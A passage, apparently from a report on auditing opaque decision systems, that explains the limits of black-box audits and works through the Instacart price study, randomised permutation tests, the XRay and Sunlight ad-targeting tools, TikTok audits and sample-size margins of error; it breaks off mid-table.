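Both theorems hold even if the auditor observes every input and the system involves no chance. A complete feature list would therefore not remove the limits they establish, which arise because the auditor cannot reset the system. In Feng and Stiller's setting, each input had one fixed answer, so an auditor who queried every input could be certain. If the lender's software has a memory, an auditor who submitted all 1,048,576 combinations would still have seen only one of the possible histories.

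The theorems rule out certainty, but auditors can still gather strong evidence. Medical researchers have the same problem, since they cannot both give a drug to a mouse and withhold it from the same mouse. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a system has interference exactly when the sensitive input can have a causal effect on what the observer sees while the other inputs stay fixed. Auditors can therefore use the methods of experimental science, especially random assignment, to make it unlikely that they wrongly report that a system uses an input. The paper offers no such method for showing that a system does not use an input and leaves that problem to future work.

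### Other companies' inputs

Unknown inputs would remain a problem even if the auditor could reset the system. The definition compares histories that differ only in the sensitive input, and an auditor cannot check whether unseen inputs match. For example, Google's adverts depend on advertisers' instructions. If an advertiser changes its instructions between two tests, the adverts may change whether or not Google uses gender.

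Tschantz and colleagues suggest treating Google and its advertisers as one combined system. The advertisers' instructions then become internal messages, which the auditor no longer has to hold fixed, but the conclusion is weaker. If Google passes a visitor's gender to an advertiser and the advertiser changes its instructions in response, the combined system has interference even though Google alone may not.

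The lender might also send each application to an outside firm that checks for fraud. If the firm gives renters worse scores, the lender will refuse more of them even if its own software doesn't use their answer about renting. The result is the same for the refused applicants, but a regulator who wants to fix the problem needs to know which company to question.

### A gap that test accounts cannot show

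Suppose one of the unknown inputs records whether the applicant has held an account with the lender for at least two years, and the lender approves exactly those who have. Among real applicants, 80% of non-renters and 40% of renters have held an account that long, so the group gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points.

The auditor opens 1,000 test accounts, half of them as renters. The lender refuses every one because all the accounts are new, so the auditor finds no gap between renters and other applicants. Opening 100,000 new accounts would give the same result.

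An auditor might become suspicious after a thousand refusals in a row, but a small change to the lender's rule would remove that clue. Suppose the lender also approves people without the history if they earn above the set amount. In each group, half of the people with the history and half of those without it earn that much. The lender now approves half of the test accounts in each group, so its decisions look ordinary and even-handed. Among real applicants, it approves 90% of non-renters (the 80% with the history and half of the remaining 20%) and 70% of renters (the 40% with the history and half of the remaining 60%). The audit still finds no gap, although the real gap is 20 percentage points.

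Changing the answer about renting never changes a decision, so the auditor could correctly report that the lender does not use that answer. This would not show that renters get decisions as favorable as those other applicants get.

Test accounts can also exaggerate a gap. The lender might approve everyone with a two-year history and, among the rest, only non-renters. If the test accounts have no such history, it will approve every non-renting one and refuse every renting one, so the audit will find a gap of 100 percentage points. Among real applicants, the lender approves all the non-renters and the 40% of renters who have a two-year history, so the gap is 60 points.

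### Why test accounts cover only a slice of the feature space

An unknown input still has a value in a test account, usually the default that the system assigns when it has no other information. A new account, for example, has no purchases, no past loans and no familiar device. The auditor can set the 12 disclosed features, but if the other eight stay at their defaults, the auditor can test only 2^12 (4,096) of the 1,048,576 combinations, or one in 256.

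At one query a second, the auditor could test all 4,096 in a little over an hour. The results would be complete only for new accounts. If half of real applicants had the default value on each of the eight features, and the features were independent, only one applicant in 256 would have all eight defaults. Some defaults, such as a code for missing data, might not match any real applicant.

Auditors can change some inputs from their defaults by using their test accounts, for example to watch videos for a week on a video app or to buy things on a shopping site. But they have to guess which activities matter, and some inputs, such as a two-year account history, take a long time to build up. YouTube's recommender takes thousands of features, according to Le Merrer and Tredan, so an auditor is very unlikely to guess them all.

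Better analysis of a system's outputs cannot fill in the missing cases. Auditors sometimes plot how the output changes as they vary one feature, but they can only do this for features they can set. Hansen (2023), in *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, finds that such plots have severe limitations when the auditor has no access to the system's internals. Hansen also questions whether audits that rely on such methods are valid when the stakes are high and the parties' interests conflict.

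### A gap that looks like the use of a protected feature

The auditor can avoid the defaults by asking real people to apply from their own accounts. The unknown inputs then have realistic values, but they differ from person to person in ways the auditor cannot see.

Suppose the law forbids the lender from using an applicant's sex. The auditor recruits 200 men and 200 women who all give the same 12 answers, and the lender approves 150 of the men and 100 of the women. The lender may be guessing people's sex from their first names and favouring men, or it may be approving exactly those people whose phone contract is in their own name, which happens to be true of 150 of the men and 100 of the women.

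The table gives approval rates under each rule, on the assumption that a lender who decides by first name approves 75% of men and 50% of women, regardless of their phone contracts.

| Applicants | Lender goes by first name | Lender goes by phone contract |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a contract in their own name | 75% | 100% |
| Women with a contract in their own name | 50% | 100% |
| Men without one | 75% | 0% |
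| Women without one | 50% | 0% |
| All men | 75% | 75% |
| All women | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who does not know about the phone contracts sees only the last two rows, which are the same under both rules. Recruiting more volunteers would make the 75% and 50% estimates more precise but would not help the auditor choose between the explanations. Asking the existing volunteers about their phone contracts would show which explanation is correct, but the auditor has no reason to ask.

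Knowing the rule would still leave open why the lender adopted it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) surveys economists' explanations for why otherwise similar people get different treatment. Decision-makers may prefer one group, or they may have no such preference but use group membership to predict something they care about, such as how productive a worker will be. The difference may also come from an organisation's rules, even if the people who apply them are not prejudiced. The approvals would look the same whether the lender had found that people with their own phone contract repay more reliably or had wanted a way to turn women down.

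Auditors can also create a misleading gap. If they open all the men's test accounts on one computer and all the women's on another, and the lender uses information about the device, a gap caused by the computers will look like one caused by the applicants' sex.

### The Instacart price study

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an audit that relied on volunteers to find out whether Instacart, an American grocery delivery and pickup service, showed different people different prices. Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked on the audit with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organisation More Perfect Union. In 2022, Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software runs pricing experiments. It told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

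The team ran five tests in September 2025, at three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call and added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart baskets at the same time. In the fifth, they met in a conference room in Washington, DC, about a mile from the store. The Safeway shoppers chose in-store pickup, and the Target shoppers all entered the store's address for delivery, so that where they lived would not affect the prices. The volunteers bought nothing and sent in screenshots of the prices. Those on the video calls also completed a survey about their demographics and shopping history.

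In total, 437 people sent in prices, and the team analysed 193 of the submissions. Many of the others had missing items or showed the wrong product size or store.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7% on average. In Seattle, some shoppers saw a total of $114.34 and others saw $119.85 or $123.93. Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. There were seven such groups at the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota.

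The screenshots are strong evidence that Instacart showed people different prices for the same goods at nearly the same time. The discarded submissions barely weaken this evidence, because two valid screenshots with different prices for the same eggs are enough to show that prices differed. Instacart also confirmed that it was running price tests. In November, the team checked two products at 15 retailers with 88 volunteers and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market.

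The percentages are less certain, because the volunteers were not representative of the population and the team had to drop more than half of the submissions. The study's best-known figure, a possible extra cost of about $1,200 a year, is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates a household of four spends annually on groceries. A household would pay that much extra only if it kept getting the higher prices. Each test captured a single shopping session, so the study could not show whether people stayed in the same price group.

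### What the screenshots could not show

The team also tried to find out what determined the prices. It compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart, then used regression models to examine several of these together. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful.

That result fits Instacart's account. The company told the researchers that it assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. But the result would also fit prices based on something the survey left out. Instacart stated on its website that retailers and brands could target offers according to how close a customer was to a competing store, among other things. If prices had depended on that, comparing shoppers by age or income might well have shown no difference in prices.

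The tests were also too small to rule out a modest link with the characteristics the survey did cover. The four online tests had 179 usable submissions in total, about 45 per test. With seven price groups, that leaves six or seven people per group. The researchers did not collect shopping history for the Safeway tests, so they could not run the full analysis for everyone.

*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a February 2026 set of slides for a United Nations working group, compares Instacart's denial with patents belonging to Instacart and Eversight that mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income. Instacart said that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". The patents justify further questions, but they describe what a system could do and do not establish which data determined any shopper's price for eggs.

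It was also unclear which company had set the prices. Instacart said that retailers control their own prices on its platform. But Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. The researchers had to learn this by questioning the companies, because a screenshot shows only the final price and not who contributed to it.

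### What followed

The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart said it was ending all item price tests, and that families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would now see the same prices. It repeated that the tests had never used personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour.

Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The company had already told the researchers that brands using its advertising product may use behavioural data for discounts. An audit that compared only list prices could therefore miss differences in what people pay.

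In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing and its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. In April, Consumer Reports reported that Maryland had passed the first American law against personalized pricing in grocery stores. In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, warned in a proposed policy statement that companies may break the law if they don't tell customers how they use personal data to set prices. The FTC added that it has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances.

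The volunteer study had not established that personal data caused the price differences, as James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. On 28 October, the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Uber, Walmart and Delta Air Lines, to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, reports that Instacart again denied using consumers' personal information to set prices. The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse any company of wrongdoing. The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders to reply, so the first deadlines fall in mid-December 2026, and the FTC can go to court if they refuse.

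## Randomised tests of whether a known input matters

The Instacart team could only compare volunteers who already differed in many ways, including age, income and shopping history. Auditors who can set an input themselves are in a stronger position because they can assign it to accounts at random. To find out whether visiting car websites changes the adverts a person sees, an auditor could open ten accounts, pick five at random and use only those five to visit the websites. The accounts may still differ in ways the auditor cannot see, but a random draw is unlikely to put all the accounts of one kind in the same group, and the auditor can calculate the probability of that happening.

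### From information flow to cause and effect

An experiment like this can give evidence that a system uses an input because, as Tschantz and colleagues proved, using an input and being causally affected by it are the same thing. Their formal statement, Theorem 3, covers systems that involve chance, so it compares the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs. For some fixed setting of the other inputs, there must be two values x₁ and x₂ of the sensitive input for which

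P(Y | set X = x₁, set Z = z) ≠ P(Y | set X = x₂, set Z = z)

Here X is the sensitive input, Y is what the observer sees, and Z is the other inputs, held fixed at z. The auditor has to set X because a gap between groups does not by itself identify a cause. If the auditor sets the answer about renting and the probability of refusal changes, the answer caused the change.

An auditor who runs a proper experiment can therefore use any statistical test of independence between two quantities to test whether a system uses an input (their Corollary 1).

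### A permutation test with ten accounts

Suppose all five accounts that visited the car websites see a certain car advert and none of the other five do. Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test.

1. Before collecting any data, choose a number that measures the difference between the groups. Here it is the number of accounts with the input that saw the advert, minus the number without the input that saw it. The result is 5 − 0 = 5.
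2. Assume for the sake of argument that the websites make no difference. The same five accounts would then have seen the advert whichever five the auditor had picked.
3. Keep the ten results as they are and go through every way of picking five accounts from ten. There are C(10, 5) = 252.
4. Count the picks that give a difference of at least 5. Only one does, so p = 1/252, or about 0.4%.

This p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the input has no effect. It is not the chance that the input has no effect, which also depends on how plausible an effect was to begin with. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if p is below 5%. With ten accounts, the evidence can survive one stray result but not two:

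| Saw the advert, with the input | Saw the advert, without it | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 10.3% |

The number of accounts also limits how small p can be. With two accounts in each group, there are only six ways to assign the four accounts to the two groups, so p cannot fall below 1/6, or about 17%, however many adverts each account collects.

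Tschantz and colleagues ran the car experiment on Google's adverts 20 times, with ten fresh browsers each time. Five browsers visited sites that came up in searches such as "BMW buy", while the other five sat idle for the same period so that timing would not differ between the groups. Each browser then collected up to 50 text adverts from the Times of India's website. When the researchers counted adverts containing words such as "audi" or "car", 18 of the 20 runs had a p-value below 5%, and 13 had the lowest possible value, 1/252. When they recorded only whether a browser had seen at least one such advert, none of the runs was significant.

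Auditors therefore need to choose their measure carefully, but they cannot try several and report only the best, because each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. The paper recommends choosing the measure with a pilot study before the real experiment.

### Accounts that influence one another

Many ordinary statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but those from accounts on the same platform often are not. If an advertiser has paid for 100 showings, for example, each showing to one account leaves fewer for the others. Tschantz and colleagues compared browsers that collected adverts alone with browsers that ran alongside seven others. In four repetitions, the browsers running alone received 37, 46, 58 and 57 different adverts, while those running alongside others received 25, 33, 47 and 52.

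Adverts shown to the same account are also related to each other. In another test, two browsers each loaded a news page 200 times, and each seemed to get one kind of advert for a while before switching to another. Fifty adverts from one account are therefore much weaker evidence than one advert from each of 50 accounts.

The chi-squared test, a standard test of independence, does not account for this if an auditor applies it to individual adverts. In the car experiment, it produced p-values as low as 3 × 10^-33. The researchers then repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car websites, so there was no effect to find. The chi-squared test still produced 12 significant differences. Each version of the permutation test produced one, about the number expected by chance in 20 runs at a 5% threshold.

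The permutation test avoids the problem because it relies only on the auditor's random draw. If the websites make no difference, the accounts would have competed for adverts in the same way whichever five were picked to visit them, so all 252 picks are equally likely. But influence between accounts can still hide a real effect. If Google linked the ten browsers and showed car adverts to all of them because five had visited car websites, the two groups would look the same.

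### Testing many inputs at once

Testing inputs one at a time soon becomes expensive. At ten accounts per email, an auditor who wanted to know which of 51 emails had triggered an advert would need 510 accounts. Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues (2014), in *XRay*, instead put many inputs into each account and work out afterwards which ones explain each output. The simpler version of their method has four steps:

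1. Create the test accounts. For each account and each input, decide at random whether to include the input.
2. Collect the outputs from every account. For each advert, list the accounts that saw it, and draw no conclusion if there are too few.
3. Keep every input that is present in more than a set share of those accounts.
4. Check that the kept inputs also occur together in at least that share of the accounts. If so, report them as the trigger. If not, report that the advert does not target any of the tracked inputs.

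The method does not require an input to be in every account on the list, because an advert sometimes reaches accounts it was not aimed at.

Their theorem states that, for N inputs and any chosen error rate ε,

C × ln N

accounts are enough to identify the inputs behind a targeted advert with probability 1 − ε. To see why a logarithm appears, suppose each account holds a random half of 1,000 emails, one email triggers the advert, and ten accounts see it. An unrelated email has one chance in 1,024 of being in all ten accounts, so on average about one of the 999 unrelated emails will match by luck. Each further account that sees the advert halves the number of lucky matches, which means that an auditor who doubles the number of emails needs only one more such account. Going from 1,000 emails to a million doubles ln N from 6.9 to 13.8, and so doubles the number of accounts.

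Combinations of inputs take far more resources to test. If an advert requires r particular emails, and each account holds a random half of the emails, only one account in 2^r will contain them all. The factor C is proportional to r × 2^r × log(1/ε). The term r × 2^r is 2 for one email, 24 for three and 10,240 for ten.

### How well XRay worked

The team relied mainly on a second version of the method, which sets its own parameters from the data. Its precision (the share of reported links that were correct) and recall (the share of true links that it found) were 80% to 90% on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube. The number of accounts needed for Gmail rose from 8 to 21 as the number of emails rose from 2 to 51.

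These scores depend on how the team decided which links were true. For Amazon and YouTube, it used the companies' own explanations, such as a note that a colouring book was recommended because of the crayons on a wish list. If such a note was wrong, agreeing with it still raised XRay's score. For Gmail, people judged from each advert which email it was aimed at. In a smaller test, the team knew the right answers because it had bought the adverts itself, in four Google campaigns aimed at the keywords Chaldean poetry, steampunk, cosplay and falconry. XRay linked all four to the right emails.

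XRay did much worse when several inputs could trigger the same output. In one Amazon experiment, Lécuyer and colleagues used three products from each of six categories. A helmet, pedals and cycling shoes might each lead to the same recommendation, so the accounts that received it might have no single product in common. Recall fell from 97% to 30%. The team raised it to 93% by finding products that attracted similar recommendations and placing them in the same accounts. This method identifies which group of products triggered a recommendation, but not which product in the group.

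The theorem also assumes that any inputs XRay does not track are either fixed or independent. Random placement helps, but an auditor can still break this assumption by accident. For example, if a script takes longer to load the emails about debt, accounts that contain them may start collecting adverts later in the day. If lenders advertise mostly in the evening, XRay could then wrongly link the lenders' adverts to the debt emails.

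An untracked input that stays fixed can hide real links, as the default values in the lender's test accounts did, but it does not create false ones. Lécuyer and colleagues also warn that on a social network, the influence of a user's friends could be as strong as the effect under study.

### Adding a measure of confidence

In a small trial of sensitive topics, an advert for shamanic healing by phone appeared in 16 accounts, all of which contained an email about depression. XRay could not attach a p-value to such a finding, but its 2015 successor, *Sunlight*, by Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, can. *Sunlight* randomly divides the accounts into two sets, uses one to suggest which inputs trigger an advert, and tests the suggestion on the other. If the same accounts were used for both steps, a coincidence that suggested a link would also count as evidence for it.

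Suppose each email is in half of the accounts, and 12 accounts in the testing set saw an advert. If 11 of them contain the suspected email, the chance of getting at least that many by luck is 13/4,096, or 0.3%. That is strong evidence if the auditor tested only one advert, but in a test of 1,000 adverts, about three would show a result at least this strong by luck.

Sunlight therefore adjusts its p-values for the number of tests. Its strictest adjustment limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. With 1,000 tests, the strongest result would then need a p-value of 0.005% or less, which would take 15 matching accounts out of 15. A milder adjustment allows some false findings but limits their expected share of reported findings to 5%.

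If the auditor assigns every input independently at random, a link that passes the test is evidence of cause and effect. But the p-values assume that accounts do not influence one another, which was not true of the browsers in the car experiment. Lecuyer and colleagues accept this risk because tests that avoid the assumption often take far more computing and find fewer links. They advise investigators to follow up any finding by other means. Their studies covered tens of thousands of adverts and found evidence against two of Google's statements that it did not target sensitive or prohibited topics.

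*Web Transparency for Complex Targeting* (Ducoffe, Lécuyer and colleagues, 2015) treats hidden inputs as noise and proves that a number of observations proportional to ln N can still identify combinations of inputs, provided the advert reaches accounts outside the target much less often than accounts inside it. An advertiser can therefore make its targeting harder to detect by showing the advert to more people outside the target, but it then pays to reach people who are less likely to buy.

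### Checking how many inputs matter

The lender claims to use 12 features. An auditor might want to check that no more than 12 affect its decisions, without identifying them. In computer science, a yes/no function of n inputs is a k-junta if it depends on at most k of them. A junta tester must, with high probability, accept every k-junta and reject any function that would need at least a share ε of its answers changed to become one.

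Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error*, give the standard bound on the number of queries as

O(k log k + k/ε)

where O means "up to a constant multiplier". The total number of features, n, does not appear, so the bound is the same for 20 features as for 20 million, much as the number of wrong guesses in Blum's model did not depend on the size of the catalogue. For a fixed ε, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With k = 12 and ε = 1%, the larger term, k/ε, is 1,200. The paper's own contribution is a tester for functions that rarely answer "yes", such as a fraud alarm. It needs only slightly more queries, but the auditor must also be able to draw random cases that set off the alarm.

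In these tests, the auditor first divides the features at random into blocks. The auditor then takes an approved application and a refused one, changes half of the blocks in the approved application to the refused applicant's values, and submits the hybrid. If the lender refuses it, at least one feature in the changed blocks matters. If the lender approves it, at least one feature in the remaining blocks matters, because changing those as well would produce the refused application. The auditor keeps halving the candidate blocks in this way until only one is left, which contains a relevant feature. With 144 blocks this takes about eight queries, however many features each block contains.

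The auditor then looks for two applications that match on that block and still get different decisions, which leads to another relevant block. If the auditor finds more than 12 relevant blocks, at least 13 features matter and the lender's claim is false.

At each step, the auditor submits a hybrid of two cases, which requires setting every feature. On the lender's web page, the auditor can set only 12 of the 20. If the other eight stay at their default values, the auditor can never find more than 12 features that matter, so the lender will pass even if it uses all 20. If those eight change between queries, a hidden change could reverse a decision and lead the auditor to the wrong block.

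### Two audits of TikTok

Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, tested whether a user's apparent politics affect the comments they see. They trained ten accounts to look left-leaning and ten to look right-leaning. For at least three days, each account searched for five channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each. They kept the 17 accounts whose recommended videos matched their intended leaning and added five accounts with no history. All 22 then opened the same 65 videos about the 2024 American election, which came from politically neutral channels.

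For each video, the researchers checked whether the top ten comments differed more between the groups than within them. They used 1,000 random reshufflings to see how large a difference chance could produce. All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but on some videos the order depended on the group. In a cluster of 14 videos with strong effects, every p-value was below 1%. In 65 independent tests, chance alone would produce fewer than one p-value that low on average. These tests were not fully independent, because the same accounts watched every video.

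Yan and Wu do not report assigning the political leanings at random, and they dropped three accounts after seeing TikTok's recommendations to those accounts. Random assignment therefore does not fully justify their p-values. The design also could not separate the effect of political leaning from that of the particular channels each group had watched. TikTok may have inferred a political leaning, or it may have responded to an interest in Fox News as it would to an interest in a cookery channel.

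The audit also could not determine whether TikTok favours comments that users agree with. The videos with the strongest reordering tended to have one-sided discussions, which left few opposing comments to move up or down. Only five of the 14 videos, all from the public-affairs broadcaster C-SPAN, had enough comments from both sides, and their results were mixed.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave several TikTok accounts the same viewing history by recording the data that the mobile app sent while one account watched videos, then replaying it from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, TikTok offered four of these cloned accounts about as many cooking videos as it offered the original account, and considerably more than it offered accounts with no history.

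The team then tested how users can remove a topic from their feed, using two clones for each behaviour. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested". The clones that used the button watched each cooking video first, so the drop from 30.5% to 4.75% isolates the button's effect. Comparing them with the clones that skipped cooking videos does not isolate it, because those two groups also differed in what they watched.

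Fifteen longer runs covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced the unwanted topic significantly more than skipping did. Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts start watching the topic again. The topic became significantly more common again in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had been skipping it, and in five for accounts that had used the button.

Those significance tests treat every video as an independent observation, so two accounts that each received 200 videos count as 400 observations. A permutation test on two accounts per group could not give a p-value below 17%. The repetition across runs is better evidence. In all five cooking runs, the account that went back to watching got more cooking videos than the matching account that kept skipping. If the two accounts in each pair had been interchangeable, the chance of this result would have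 been 1 in 32.

Sports betting videos came back after skipping in only two of five runs. The audit could not determine whether TikTok handles the topic differently, perhaps because of its rules on gambling content, or has fewer such videos to show. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) also could not identify the cause of a result. Four of its 68 accounts watched political videos from both sides and received more left-leaning ones, with a reported p-value of about 2 × 10^-22. All four behaved the same way, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that popular videos and news events may explain the imbalance.

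### What positive and null results can support

If an auditor assigns an input at random, treats the accounts alike otherwise and gets a small p-value, that is good evidence that the input changed the output for at least some accounts, even if the auditor does not know what the other inputs are. But the result does not show how the input had its effect. The platform may have used it directly or turned it into a derived feature, or an advertiser may have responded to it. Sunlight cannot identify the company responsible or distinguish a deliberate choice from a pattern that an algorithm learned.

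A positive result also does not show how common the effect is among real users. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Google might treat accounts differently if it suspects they are automated. The experiment would still have found a real use of the input, but perhaps one that ordinary users never encounter.

A null result supports a much weaker conclusion, because the permutation test can only provide evidence that a system uses an input. Small experiments easily miss large effects. If an advert reaches 60% of accounts with the input and 20% of accounts without it, a test with five accounts in each group has only about a 14% chance of a significant result. With 50 accounts in each group, the test would almost always detect the effect.

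If a large experiment finds no effect, the auditor can reasonably say that the input, set in this way on these accounts, probably had no large effect on the outputs measured during the test. A longer test might still find one. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit the 100 websites most popular with women and another the 100 most popular with men, and checked what gender Google listed for each. Google took just over 30 hours to list a gender for either browser, so an auditor who stopped after a day would have seen no effect on that listing, however many browsers they had used.

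## Estimating rates and gaps from a limited number of queries

A randomised test can show that renting affects some of the lender's decisions, but not how much worse real renters fare overall. An auditor needs a random sample of real applicants to estimate that gap, but does not need to know any of the features.

Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 renters and 1,000 other people at random from last year's applicants and looks up whether the lender approved each one. These people applied with their own account history, device and card spending, so the software had the real values of all 20 features, including the eight the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor can therefore estimate each group's approval rate, and the gap between them, by recording only each person's group and the decision.

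This method would have detected the 20-point gap, which the test accounts missed because they were all new. With approval rates of 90% for non-renters and 70% for renters, an estimate from samples of 1,000 real applicants per group would usually fall within about 3.4 points of the true gap.

### How the error depends on the number of cases

At 95% confidence, the margin of error for a group gap is roughly

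1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people sampled. If the auditor drew many such samples, about 95% of the estimates would fall within this margin of the true gap. The margin is widest when both approval rates are 50%:

| Cases per group | Margin of error in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points |
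| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points |

As with the rule of three, the formula does not include the size of the feature space, so the margins are the same for a lender with a million possible cases and a recommender with 10^150 possible histories. But cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cases.

Suppose the law tolerates a gap of up to five points, and the auditor finds that the lender approved 62% of renters and 70% of everyone else. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error is 4.1 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 12 points, and the auditor cannot be confident that the lender broke the limit. With 10,000 per group, the range narrows to 6.7 to 9.3 points, which is entirely above the limit.

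The smaller group usually limits the precision of an estimated gap. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on cryptographic certificates for models, gives the sample size for this kind of audit in terms of the smaller group's number of cases multiplied by the square of the tolerated error. If the auditor can find only 100 renters, the margin of error stays at about 9.8 percentage points in the worst case, even with a million non-renters.

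### How subgroups use up the sample

A lender can approve two large groups at the same rate while treating people within each group unequally. Suppose there are equal numbers of renting men, renting women, non-renting men and non-renting women. If the lender approves 80% of renting women and non-renting men but only 40% of the other two groups, it approves 60% of renters, 60% of non-renters, 60% of men and 60% of women. An auditor who checks renting and sex separately will find no gap in approval rates.

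Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes/no attributes produce 2^10, or 1,024, subgroups. If the subgroups were equally common, a sample of 20,000 people would contain about 20 from each, and the margin of error for the gap between any two would be about 31 points. To bring the margin back to 4.4 points, the auditor would need 1,000 people from each subgroup, or 1,024,000 in total.

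Real subgroups also vary greatly in size. If each of ten attributes applied to one person in ten, independently of the others, only one person in ten billion would have all ten, and that subgroup would probably be empty.

Testing all 1,024 subgroups would also produce about 51 false alarms at the usual 5% threshold, even if the lender treated everyone alike. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits have the same problem, and that it is worse when nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be.

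Choosing queries carefully can reduce the number an auditor needs. However, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even an auditor who uses earlier answers to choose later queries needs a minimum number, which depends on how complex the possible differences between groups are.

### Cases from the wrong population

All these margins assume that the sample comes from the lender's real applicants. Godinot and colleagues note that auditors typically do not know how a system's real cases are distributed. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an auditor samples from a different population.

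The distance between two populations can be measured as the largest difference in how often any set of cases occurs in each. For example, if 30% of the auditor's cases are of a kind that never occurs among real applicants, and the populations otherwise match, the distance is 0.3. One theorem states that when the distance is α, the error in the estimated gap can also be α.

Their proof constructs a system that behaves fairly only on the cases that really occur. Suppose the lender recognises the device of every real applicant and approves half of the renters and half of the non-renters, so there is no gap between the two groups. When it does not recognise a device, it approves every non-renter and refuses every renter. If 30% of the auditor's cases come from an unrecognised device, the auditor will find a gap of 30 percentage points. More queries will make this figure more precise without correcting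 it.

The error can exceed α if the difference is concentrated in a small group. If renters are 10% of applicants and the auditor's sample misrepresents half of them, the two populations are only 0.05 apart, but the error in the gap could reach 50 percentage points.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested the problem on real data by training a model on Californian census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Among Californians, the gap between men and women in the model's predictions was one percentage point. When they used residents of another state instead, their estimates of this gap were off by about 13 points on average. An auditor who used people from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded a 20-point limit.

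That limit is a loose reading of the "80% rule", a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the highest rate is 50%, the rule allows a gap of only ten percentage points. A stricter limit would probably have produced wrong verdicts in more states.

In experiments on two census datasets, an auditor knew every attribute's possible values but not how common they were, so the auditor invented cases by giving each value the same chance. The resulting estimate slowly approached a wrong figure.

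As a remedy, the paper proposes that the provider run the model on its own data and release the cases and decisions in a form that protects people's privacy. For example, the provider can change some values at random, with a probability that the auditor knows. Suppose it reverses each recorded decision with a probability of 0.25. If 60% of the released records show an approval, the true rate is about 70%, because 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. The random changes increase the margin of error, so the auditor would need between four and five times as many records for the same precision.

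Another way is to generate artificial records that preserve the relationship between group and decision. With weak privacy protection, these records gave much more accurate estimates than the invented cases, but stronger protection made the estimates worse. Both versions also depend on the provider being honest, since it chooses the data and runs the model.

### Bounds when group membership is missing

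An auditor may have the right applicants but not know each one's group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that American lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Auditors therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used such estimates in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

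Kallus and colleagues prove that such clues generally cannot determine the gap, even with unlimited data. The gap can be determined only if, for practically every applicant, the clues determine either the person's group or the decision. Otherwise, several gaps fit the same records, so the researchers calculate the full range of possible gaps instead of a single estimate.

Suppose 100 people, 40 of them renters, apply to the lender, and the lender approves 70. The auditor doesn't know which applicants rent. At one extreme, the lender approved all 40 renters and only 30 of the 60 non-renters, so the approval rate for renters was 50 percentage points higher. At the other, it approved all 60 non-renters and only ten renters, so the rate for non-renters was 75 points higher. The auditor can't tell from the totals alone which group had the higher approval rate.

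Now suppose the auditor also knows where the applicants live, and a housing survey shows how many in each neighbourhood rent:

| Neighbourhood | Renters | Non-renters | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| West | 4 | 56 | 50 |

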